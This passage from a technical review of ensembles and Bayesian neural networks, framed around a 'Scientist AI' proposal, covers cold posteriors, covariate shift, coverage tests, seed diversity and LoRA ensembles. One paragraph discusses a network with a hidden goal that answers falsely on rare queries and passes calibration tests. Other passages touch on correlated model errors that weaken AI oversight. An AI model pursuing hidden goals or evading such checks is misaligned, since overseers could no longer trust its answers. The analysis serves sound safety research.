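With b = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the expected squared error falls from 0.05 for one network to 0.0116 for 25 networks, and no number of networks brings it below 0.01. The choice of seeds hardly matters with 25 networks, so there is little reason to average over ensembles as well. More levels of averaging would not remove the shared error b.

The result of averaging is also again one predictor, with one output for each query, so a low average loss still leaves room for large errors on rare queries. Averaging can even destroy a property that every member had. Consider two networks whose outputs for P(Y | X) both equal P(X and Y) / P(X), as they should:

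| | P(X) | P(X and Y) | P(Y given X) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First network | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Second network | 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.305 |

In the last row, 0.241 / 0.5 is 0.482, not 0.305. The target posterior is never inconsistent in this way. To avoid the inconsistency, the operator would have to give more weight to the network that assigned X a higher probability whenever a question assumes X.

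### Skalse and Greenblatt on whether Bayesian methods add anything

Joar Skalse and Ryan Greenblatt, two AI safety researchers, debated online whether the Bayesian part of Bengio's plan offers anything that an ordinary ensemble does not. Greenblatt thought it offered little. He argued that training a network from random starting weights is roughly like drawing a sample from a Bayesian posterior, so an ensemble is already a set of such samples. If trained networks learn a misleading pattern in the data, he reasoned, most networks in the posterior will too. He added that someone with a better prior could build it into ordinary training.

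Greenblatt was also more worried about capable networks that understand a new situation and still behave badly than about networks that misunderstand it. He saw no reason why a Bayesian posterior would contain well-behaved networks if an ensemble did not.

Skalse replied that networks often make confident errors in unfamiliar situations because they rely on one of several patterns that fit the training data. His examples include a network that was supposed to tell types of tanks apart but learned to tell night from day. A learner that kept track of every plausible pattern would be less likely to make such errors, but he thinks a small ensemble does not do this well in practice.

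Skalse accepted that a Bayesian learner with the same prior as ordinary networks would, in the limit, behave much like a large ensemble. But the ensemble might have to be extremely large, and an explicitly Bayesian method might achieve the same behaviour with less computation. It might also make guarantees easier to prove, or use a prior that people can read and change. He called these benefits speculative until there is a concrete algorithm to analyse.

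Greenblatt also asked how a system that is cautious about a million hypotheses could ever act. Skalse answered that hypotheses can differ in detail and still agree on what matters. For example, nobody can guess the floor plan of a randomly chosen building, but almost every plausible plan includes a door.

An ensemble could miss improbable hypotheses that a full posterior would include. If a hypothesis has posterior probability s, then N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − s)^N. If s is 20%, five draws miss the hypothesis about a third of the time, and fifty almost never do. If s is 1%, fifty draws still miss it about 61% of the time. This hardly matters for averaging, because a hypothesis with a weight of 1% can change the average by at most 0.01. It would matter for a system that blocks an action whenever any hypothesis predicts harm. Greenblatt expected such a system to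 be paralysed, since at low enough probabilities some hypothesis would almost always predict harm.

Greenblatt has the stronger case on averaging over weights, because Skalse grants that the two methods converge. Skalse's point about a readable prior applies better to a distribution over theories. For theories, the Scientist AI does roughly what Greenblatt recommends. It builds a different prior into training by simulating examples from theories, and it ends with a single network. The remaining reason to use a Bayesian method for that network's weights, rather than a plain ensemble, is that it might need less compute or come with stronger guarantees.

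## How well averaging over weights works in experiments

Experiments can show whether a Bayesian method for a network's weights gives better answers than a plain ensemble or a single network. Most use image and text classifiers. A smaller group uses inference networks trained on scientific simulators, where researchers know the true parameters behind every simulated data set and can check the outputs against them.

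### Three ways to approximate a weight posterior

For weights w and training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), define the energy

U(w) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) − log p(w).

The sum is the total training loss, and the last term penalizes weights with a low prior probability. The posterior is proportional to exp(−U(w)). A computer can calculate U and its gradient at any w, but not the constant that turns exp(−U) into a probability density, because computing it requires an integral over all possible weights.

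*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* avoids the constant by using only differences in energy. It treats the list of weights as the position of a particle that slides over a landscape of height U. Each round has four steps:

1. Give the particle a random momentum v.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps, in which the slope of U changes the momentum and the momentum changes the weights.
3. Compare the total energy H = U(w) + |v|²/2 at the start and the end. Accept the new position with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), and otherwise return to the old one.
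4. Record the position as one draw from the posterior.

Exact motion would keep H constant, so the third step would accept every move. Finite steps introduce small errors, and a move that raises H by 0.33 has a 72% chance of acceptance. According to *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021), these moves are accepted more often than those of other Markov chain methods. The momentum can also carry the particle uphill, so the sampler explores good weights instead of staying at the lowest point it finds.

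Variational inference instead fits a simple distribution q over networks, usually with a separate normal distribution for each weight. The training program repeatedly draws weights from q, measures how well they fit the data, and adjusts the means and standard deviations to increase

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This quantity, the *evidence lower bound*, also equals log p(D) minus the divergence of q from the posterior. Since log p(D) is fixed, increasing the bound brings q closer to the posterior. Training costs about as much as for an ordinary network, but one normal distribution per weight cannot represent several separate regions of good weights.

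A *deep ensemble*, a set of separately trained neural networks, is simpler than either. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues showed that such an ensemble can count as exactly Bayesian, and the evidence lower bound gives a short proof. If the optimizer chooses the prior as well as q, it can remove the penalty by setting the two equal. The remaining term is highest when q contains only networks with the best possible fit.

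Statisticians call learning the prior from the data *empirical Bayes*. Here the learned prior puts all its probability on the few networks that training happened to produce, and nobody could have held that belief beforehand. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an ensemble's answers resemble those of a posterior under an ordinary prior, so researchers had to measure whether they do.

### The dispute over cold posteriors

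Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that averaging over the posterior gave worse predictions than a single ordinary network. They tested ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and a text network that judges whether film reviews are positive. Their sampler resembles Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but it estimates the slope from small batches of examples and skips the acceptance step. For the photographs, it ran for 1,500 passes through the data and produced 27 networks to average.

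The team varied a *temperature* T in the distribution

p_T(w | D) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T).

At T = 1 this is the Bayesian posterior. Lower values of T sharpen it, as if the data contained each example 1/T times. If one weight setting is twice as probable as another at T = 1, it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable at T = 0.1.

For the photographs, the average at T = 1 did worse than the single network, which reached 92.2% accuracy. Temperatures below 0.1 gave much better results, and even at T = 0.0001 the average beat the single network. For the film reviews, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this the *cold posterior* effect. They also found that several earlier papers had used low temperatures, in one case because of a programming mistake.

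The effect is awkward for the Bayesian argument, because a cold posterior overcounts the evidence. The team looked for a fault in their own method. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, where T = 1 has to be best, their sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect. They found that a typical network drawn from their prior assigned most photographs to the same few classes, but changing the width of the prior did not remove the effect either. They suspected that the prior was the cause but did not establish this.

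In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) responded with an experiment that used far more computation. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a similar network, using the whole training set at every step, on 512 of Google's AI chips. Each draw took 70,248 steps, so three runs of 290 draws needed about 61 million passes through the data, compared with 200 for Wenzel's ordinary network.

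The table gives their accuracies on ordinary and on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column gives the share of ordinary photographs on which a method's top answer matched that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In the row for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, this column compares one run with the other two.

| Method | Ordinary | Corrupted | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
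| Simple small-batch sampler | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

On ordinary photographs, the Bayesian average at T = 1 beat the single network by six points and the ensemble by one. The ensemble also came closer to the Bayesian average than variational inference did, even though only variational inference is explicitly a Bayesian method. This closeness is the better reason to call ensembles approximately Bayesian, because it concerns their predictions under an ordinary prior.

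Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect largely to *data augmentation*. Wenzel's team had trained on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each photograph, which effectively adds data that the energy U does not include. Lowering the temperature partly compensates for this. When Izmailov's team turned off augmentation in the original code, the effect disappeared.

That explanation doesn't cover the film reviews, because Wenzel's team used no augmentation there. Izmailov's team also found T = 1 best on the reviews, but with a much narrower prior (a variance of 1/40 instead of 1) and a different sampler. The comparison with single networks also needs care, because the single network was trained without augmentation and reached only 83.4%. Wenzel's version, trained with augmentation and somewhat more data, reached 92.2%, a higher accuracy than the 61 million passes of sampling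 achieved.

The sampler also may not have found the whole posterior. Separate runs gave similar spreads for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but the distributions of some individual weights clearly differed between runs. Izmailov and colleagues accept that the sampler could have missed large regions of good weights.

The averages were better calibrated than the single network, which was very overconfident. The ensemble and variational inference had the best calibration, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was somewhat underconfident. The averages were less confident because the sampled networks disagreed, not because each one was cautious. For some photographs, successive draws gave the correct class a probability near 1, then near 0, then near 1 again. Averages of overconfident networks can be well calibrated if the networks disagree on the inputs they often get wrong.

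### Why the Bayesian average failed on unfamiliar inputs

The ranking reversed on the corrupted photographs. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo fell to the level of the single network, six points below the ensemble. Corrupting the photographs is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same. This test matters more here than the ordinary one, because averaging over weights is supposed to help with queries that training covered badly.

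The same group, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), examined the failure in a companion paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They pointed to heavily pixelated photographs, on which the Bayesian average scored 44% and a point estimate scored 69%. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On images with added fog or altered brightness, one version of the Bayesian average did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90%.

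The cause is easiest to see in MNIST's border pixels, which are black, with a value of 0, in every training image. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so a border pixel's weight has no effect on the training loss. The data therefore provide no evidence about that weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior.

Suppose a neuron receives 100 such pixels, and each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a corruption raises every border pixel to 0.5, the neuron's input changes by a random amount with standard deviation 0.5 × √100 = 5. Averaging over networks doesn't cancel the positive and negative changes, because the neuron replaces negative results with zero. With no other input, its average output would be 5/√(2π), or about 2, instead of 0. Later layers then receive a signal unrelated to the digit.

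Ordinary training avoids this because it usually includes a penalty on large weights. For a border pixel's weight, the penalty is the only term that matters, so training pushes the weight to zero and the network ignores the pixel. Every member of an ensemble trained this way does the same. (Without the penalty, these weights would simply keep their random starting values.)

Izmailov and colleagues show that the problem arises whenever some inputs are linear combinations of others throughout the training data. Suppose two temperature sensors in the chemical plant always agree in the simulated records. Training then determines only the sum of their weights. If one sensor later fails, the difference between the weights also affects the output, and a Bayesian average over networks takes that difference from the prior. The designers of an inference network could prevent this particular failure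 by simulating faulty sensors, if they anticipated such faults.

A closer approximation to the posterior can therefore give worse answers. Among the samplers in the first study that needed less computation, the one whose predictions most often matched those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 76.4% on corrupted photographs, while the simplest scored 78.8%. In the companion paper, lower temperatures helped with some kinds of noise, but neither they nor priors with heavier tails solved the problem.

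Izmailov and colleagues tried two other priors, and each improved accuracy under covariate shift. The first gives a low variance to combinations of first-layer weights that don't affect the network's output on the training inputs, which keeps those combinations near zero. The second, meant for corruptions that change the average brightness, constrains the sum of the weights. The failure therefore shows how much an average over weights can depend on a prior that nobody chose for its effect on unfamiliar inputs, but it isn't an argument against Bayes' rule.

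Averages may still help flag such inputs. The first study used low confidence in the average's top answer as a sign that an image was foreign. Given one CIFAR-10 photograph and one photograph of a house number, this method picked out the house number 88% of the time with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 85% with the ensemble. A specialised detector did so 99% of the time.

### Coverage tests for inference networks

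Simulation-based inference is the closest case to the Scientist AI, because its networks output posteriors. Scientists use them to estimate, for example, the masses of two colliding black holes from a gravitational wave. Here the standard check on calibration is *expected coverage*. To measure it for the 95% level, a researcher repeats three steps:

1. Draw a true parameter θ from the prior and simulate data from it.
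2. Give the network the data, and find the smallest region of parameter values to which it assigns 95% probability.
3. Record whether the region contains θ.

The expected coverage is the share of regions that contain the true value. At the 95% level, a network is overconfident if its expected coverage is below 95%, and researchers call it *conservative* otherwise.

For example, let θ be the temperature at which the side reaction in the chemical plant takes over. Suppose the exact posterior for some record is normal, with a mean of 65 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C. Two networks each output a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 °C, one with a mean of 62 °C and the other with a mean of 68 °C. Among simulated plants with this record, the true values of θ follow the exact posterior, so a region's coverage is the exact posterior probability that θ lies inside it.

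| | 95% region | Actual coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact posterior | 57.2 to 72.8 °C | 95% |
| First network | 58.1 to 65.9 °C | 55% |
| Second network | 64.1 to 71.9 °C | 55% |
| Average of the two networks | 58.7 to 71.3 °C | 88% |

If the networks make the same errors relative to the exact posterior on every record, these are also their expected coverages. Averaging helps a lot because the two networks err in opposite directions, but the average is still overconfident. If both networks had a mean of 62, the average would cover only 55%.

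In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) ran this test on seven problems, including epidemics, particle collisions and gravitational waves. They trained networks on between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations and checked each on at least 5,000 new ones. Every method they tried was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence was worse with few simulations and sometimes persisted with many. Amortized networks, which output a posterior for any data set, tended to be less overconfident than methods that fit one data set at a time.

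The team also averaged the outputs of five networks. Such a deep ensemble consistently had higher coverage than its average member, and larger ensembles had higher coverage still, but some ensembles remained overconfident. The team tried *bagging* too, which trains each member on a different random resample of the simulations. Bagging did not always raise coverage, perhaps because each member trains on fewer distinct examples.

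Good coverage is a weak requirement. As with the calibration of untrained networks, a system can meet it by ignoring the data and returning the prior. Coverage is also an average over simulated data sets. If a network's 95% regions contain the truth 96% of the time on 99% of data sets, but only 5% of the time on the other 1%, its expected coverage is 95.1%. The network would count as conservative, even though its regions almost always miss the truth on that 1%.

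### Bayesian neural networks with few simulations

An ensemble is a crude approximation to a weight posterior, so Delaunoy and colleagues tested whether a Bayesian neural network does better when simulations are scarce. They used variational inference and the weight prior they had designed so that averaging over untrained networks gives roughly the prior over parameters. To summarise calibration, they averaged actual minus stated coverage over all levels. A score of 0 is consistent with perfect calibration, and a network whose actual coverage is ten percentage points below the stated coverage at every level would score −0.1.

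With this prior and T = 1, the Bayesian networks had positive scores, and conservative regions, even with only about ten simulations. In the team's illustration, a single network trained on so few simulations excluded most of the plausible parameter values. Part of the Bayesian networks' success comes from staying close to the prior over parameters when there is little data. They needed very large numbers of simulations to give the true parameters as much probability as the other methods did. A poorly chosen weight prior gave bad calibration or prevented learning, much as in the experiments on covariate shift.

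Lowering the temperature to 0.01 produced informative answers from fewer simulations. It sometimes made the answers overconfident, but less so than a single network's. In this version, the temperature reduces only the penalty for departing from the prior, which has the same effect as counting every simulation 100 times.

The team needed this setting for their most realistic test, which estimated how much matter the universe contains and how unevenly it is spread. Each simulation had taken about 800 processor-hours, and the team used 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. A single network could be overconfident when trained on few simulations. The Bayesian network was conservative and needed only a few hundred simulations to give informative, calibrated answers, which makes it useful to scientists with slow simulators. However, a distribution that treats 1,800 simulations as 180,000 is not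 the Bayesian posterior over the weights, so the success is due to tuning as well as to Bayes' rule.

Delaunoy's thesis, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (dated December 2024, put online in 2026), covers these experiments and an alternative called *balancing*, which adds a term to the training objective to discourage overconfidence in a single network. The thesis reports that balanced networks are often calibrated or underconfident, but presents Bayesian networks as the better choice when simulations are few.

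### What better calibration is worth

In both classifiers and inference networks, averaging made the outputs less overconfident on data like the training data. Deep ensembles achieved much of this improvement with a small fraction of the compute that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needed. There are also ways to reduce overconfidence without averaging. Besides balancing, Hermans and colleagues suggest correcting the stated credibility levels after training. If tests show that a network's 99% regions contain the true value 95% of the time, the operator can report them as 95% regions.

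This correction works on a single network and needs only fresh simulations, which a Scientist AI could generate in large numbers. Averaging has a clearer advantage when simulations take a lot of compute, or when the operator wants to use disagreement among the ensemble's members as a warning about a particular query. The correction adjusts only the average level of confidence, so it can leave a badly wrong answer to a rare query unchanged.

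The coverage tests also draw their data from the same simulator as the training examples, and Hermans and colleagues assume that this simulator describes reality correctly. The tests therefore don't show whether averaging protects an inference network from covariate shift, under which the most faithful Bayesian average did badly on photographs.

None of these experiments tested for hidden goals. A network with such a goal could give calibrated answers to almost every query and depart from the target only where a false answer would serve the goal. If those queries make up one in a million, a coverage test with 5,000 random cases has about a 0.5% chance of including at least one. Even if it did, one miss among 5,000 regions would barely change the measured coverage.

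## How differently networks trained from different random seeds behave

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble cancels only the errors that differ between its members, and in most ensembles the members differ only in their random seeds. Researchers have measured how differently networks that differ only in seed behave, first in small image and text models and more recently in large language models.

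### Measures of functional diversity

One way to compare two networks is by their weights. The *cosine similarity* of two lists of weights,

cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁·w₂ / (|w₁| |w₂|),

is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. But the two-neuron network that outputs x has a cosine similarity of −1 to its copy with the neurons swapped, although the two give identical answers. Measures of functional diversity therefore compare outputs.

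The *disagreement rate* is the share of test inputs on which two networks give different top answers. It can be high even when the networks' scores are equal. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of a language model fine-tuned with two seeds, where both versions are 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of their predictions. This is the lowest possible agreement when both versions are 60% accurate.

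For an inference network this measure is too coarse. Outputs of 0.01 and 0.40 both make "no runaway" the likelier answer, but only the first would let the operator heat the tank. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* uses the probabilities themselves. It is the members' mean Kullback–Leibler divergence from their average, which is the disagreement term in the entropy decomposition. The variance of the outputs is another option, and it has an exact meaning under squared error. If y is 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no, then

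(1/M) Σ (q_m − y)² − (q̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (q_m − q̄)².

The left side is how much lower the loss of the averaged output is than the members' mean loss, and the right side is the variance of the members' outputs. For outputs of 0.01 and 0.60, both sides equal 0.087 whichever answer is right.

None of these measures shows whether two networks fail on the same inputs. For questions with right and wrong answers, *error consistency* does. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which two networks are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

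c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

and the error consistency is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A k of 0 means that the networks' errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a k of 1 means that the networks fail on exactly the same questions. For example, two of D'Amour's ResNet-50 copies gave the same answer to 84% of the standard photographs, and the copies' mean accuracy was 75.9%. At that accuracy, unrelated errors would give a c_exp of 0.634, so k was at least 0.56.

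Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that k counts two different wrong answers as agreement and doesn't account for the networks' confidence. Their alternative, CAPA, replaces c_obs with the probability that answers sampled from the two models' output probabilities would match, and adjusts for chance in a similar way. CAPA suits multiple-choice exams better than inference networks, because if two members both correctly output 0.5, their sampled answers would match only half the time even though their outputs are identical.

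### Independent seeds and samples around one solution

In 2019, ensembles were already beating approximate Bayesian neural networks in experiments, and nobody was sure why. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested the idea that the Bayesian approximations stay close to one solution while separate training runs reach solutions that behave differently. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Around a trained network they then generated others in four ways:

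- by moving the weights in random directions
- by *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen neurons
- by drawing each weight from its own normal distribution, fitted to the last stretch of training
- by drawing the weights from a normal distribution that also captures how they moved together during that stretch

The separately trained networks had weights almost at right angles to each other, and their answers differed widely. The networks generated around one solution sometimes had weights far from the original network's, but still gave similar answers to it. At a given accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed more than networks generated by any of the four methods. The gap was wider on harder problems and with more powerful networks.

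The team also took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They compared sets of five networks. Higher values mean more disagreement.

| How the five networks arose | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| --- | --- |
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
| Different moments of one training run | 0.153 |
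| Normal distribution with joint movements | 0.087 |
| Separate normal distribution for each weight | 0.034 |

The last row resembles the simplest form of variational inference, so these numbers help explain why that method matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo less closely than an ensemble did. Even separate runs were far from independent. Two networks with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree on about 19% of photographs when sorting them into ten classes, and Fort and colleagues found that real pairs disagreed less than limits calculated this way.

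The July 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still gives this explanation for the success of ensembles. It adds that ensembles commonly have five members, with diminishing returns beyond that.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a more extreme case in language. They trained 100 copies of one pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On ordinary test examples, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

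The team then tested the copies on a diagnostic set in which shared words are misleading. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", and a network that only checks for shared words will get this wrong. On such swaps of subject and object, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

An ensemble of these copies would not have solved the problem. Their mean accuracy on the swaps was 19%, so a majority of the copies can have been right on at most 38% of the examples. On passive sentences there was little variety to exploit, because no copy got more than 4% right. ("The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers.)

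On the ordinary test, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, which puts their error consistency at 0.74 or higher. All 100 copies were wrong on the same 526 of 9,815 examples, about a third of a typical copy's errors. Some of these examples arguably have wrong labels, but others require counting or knowledge of the world. The experiment is usually cited for the variation between copies, but the shared errors matter just as much for an ensemble.

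McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many minima that a network is equally likely to reach, so the one it reaches is a matter of chance. As remedies, they propose networks with stronger built-in assumptions and training sets that cover more kinds of sentence.

### Ensembles compared with larger single networks

These two studies compared networks of the same size. An operator with a fixed budget could train one larger network instead of an ensemble. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether an ensemble offers anything that a larger network does not.

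One study compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network of about the same overall quality. For each photograph, it measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary photographs and 0.76 on a newly collected test set, so the ensemble and the wider network mostly fixed the same errors. Across many designs, ensembles also did no better on unfamiliar data than single networks with the same score on familiar data.

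Abe and colleagues also found that members disagreed more on unfamiliar photographs, as expected. But among photographs on which the individual members were equally uncertain, they disagreed nearly as much on familiar ones as on unfamiliar ones. For these classifiers, then, disagreement added little to the members' own uncertainty as a warning that a photograph was unfamiliar. This may not carry over to inference networks, because a member can be uncertain for good reason when the target itself is near 0.5.

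*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) reports that splitting one wide network into several independent ones improves performance if the memory budget is large enough. Abe's team still recommends ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, since a single network of equal quality isn't always easy to train.

If seeds alone give too little variety, designers could reward ensemble members for disagreeing. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tried four such training objectives in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023). Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks but harmed 61% of 134 ensembles of large ones. On ImageNet, the strongest reward lowered an ensemble's accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

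The reason is that large classifiers are confident and correct on most inputs. If every member gives the right class a probability of 0.99, they can only disagree more if at least one of them gets worse, and the reward for disagreement applies to these inputs too. Networks that predict an unbounded number don't have this problem, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found that rewarding disagreement could help even large networks of this kind. An inference network falls between the two cases. Its members' errors can cancel when the target is 0.5, but when the target is close to 0 or 1, large errors are possible in only one direction.

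The team also built more than 1,000 ensembles from existing networks of different designs. Among ensembles whose members were of similar quality, mixing designs helped slightly. However, the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which gave nearly identical predictions.

### How correlated errors limit an ensemble

A short calculation shows what shared errors cost. Suppose each of M members has an error e_m with mean zero and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by M². There are M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

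Var(ē) = [Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

The first term does not depend on M, so adding members shrinks only the second. With ρ = 0.6, five members reduce the variance to 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of a single network's, fifty reduce it to 0.608, and no ensemble can reduce it below 0.6.

| Correlation ρ | 5 members | 50 members | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.314 | 0.3 |
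| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.608 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.902 | 0.9 |

Fifty members with ρ = 0.6 are therefore equivalent to only about 1.6 independent ones. A ρ of 0.6 is realistic, because the ResNet-50 copies had an error consistency of at least 0.56, which is a similar correlation computed on whether each answer is right or wrong.

The limit ρσ² corresponds to the squared shared error b² in the earlier calculation, so ρ is the fraction of the variance that all members share.

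A single ρ averages over queries, so it can hide large differences between them. The copies of BERT varied greatly on swapped subjects and objects, so adding ensemble members would at least have revealed the problem there. They hardly varied on passives, so adding members would not have revealed a problem with those.

### Seeds and shared errors in large language models

Training a large language model many times is expensive, so the most thorough study of seeds uses small models. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was much the same across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, whose training loss had spiked. The runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, with agreement of about 0.5 at the end of training on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is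 perfect.

Larger models seem to converge more across seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions first converged and then diverged. Late in training, the larger models' predictions converged again, but the smaller models' did not. Convergence was weaker for rare words than for common ones, which fits the argument that a low average loss is weak evidence of how a model handles rare queries.

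Two other studies also found that the seed mattered more in some cases than in others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra stage of training at 3 billion parameters with three seeds. The effect had the same direction for all three seeds in every category of practical task, but ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points on a grammar benchmark. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds of small language models on thousands of combinations of grammatical pattern and training condition. The median gap between the best and worst seed's learning score was 0.02, but the gap was 0.16 or more in a tenth of the combinations and tended to be larger where accuracy was low.

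Models from different companies differ in much more than their seeds, but they still make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In the first collection, which covered 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In the second, which covered 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

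Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this. Wrong answer keys may explain some of it, because accurate models will agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. Both studies used models from around 2024 and earlier, so neither covers today's strongest systems.

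These results suggest that an ensemble would remove less error for a highly capable inference network than it does for small classifiers. The ensemble's members would have more in common than models from competing companies do.

### Members that share one pretrained base

Developers usually train a large model once on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it for particular uses. Building an ensemble of such models would take the least compute if developers fine-tuned one pretrained base several times, as McCoy's team did with BERT. The members would then share every error in the base that fine-tuning does not correct.

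Suppose an ensemble member's error has three independent parts of equal variance, one from the design and the data, one from the pretraining run and one from fine-tuning. Members with a shared base have the first two parts in common, so the correlation between their errors is ρ = 2/3. Members with separate bases share only the first part, so ρ = 1/3. Averaging five members with a shared base leaves 0.73 of a single network's error variance, compared with 0.47 for five with separate bases. In this example, two separately pretrained networks do as well as an unlimited number of fine-tuned copies of one base, but they need twice the pretraining compute.

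The real proportions are unknown. McCoy's team conjectured that its copies would have varied more if each had been pretrained separately. In Kim and colleagues' data, two Llama models with related bases gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. However, copies of the same base can still behave differently. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding that copies of BERT that coped with misleading shared words lie in different low-loss regions from copies that didn't, although all of them started from the same pretrained weights.

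Repeated fine-tuning can also produce models that agree on one behaviour but differ widely on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned three separate times to reason in Greek. All three versions always reasoned in Greek and at similar length, but the share of questions on which they never gave the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Three runs are too few to measure such variation well. In one case, the estimated standard deviation was 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. For an ensemble of five networks with normally distributed outputs, the 95% interval still runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimated standard deviation, so the disagreement within a typical ensemble is only a rough warning signal.

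## Cheaper averaging over part of a large pretrained network

An ensemble's members would have less in common if each were pretrained separately, but few operators can pay for several pretraining runs of a large network, or even hold the resulting networks in memory. A network with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so an ensemble of five needs a terabyte. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, note that keeping five large language models in memory is impossible in many settings. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to average over a small part of a network while the rest, the *base*, keeps its pretrained weights.

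### Low-rank adapters

Most of these methods build on *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, a common way to fine-tune language models. Let W₀ be one of the base's weight matrices, with d rows and d columns. Fine-tuning leaves W₀ as it is and trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns. The network then uses

W = W₀ + BA.

The pair (A, B) is an *adapter* of *rank* r and has 2rd parameters. With d = 4096 and r = 8, an adapter has 65,536 parameters, while W₀ has 4096², or about 16.8 million. Ten such adapters together have less than 4% as many parameters as W₀.

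A Bayesian treatment replaces the single trained adapter Δ = (A, B) with a distribution and averages over it:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, Δ) p(Δ | D) dΔ.

Even this smaller posterior is too large to handle exactly. A normal distribution that records how every pair of adapter weights varies together would need about 2.1 billion numbers for this one matrix, so all practical methods simplify further.

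### What each method makes random

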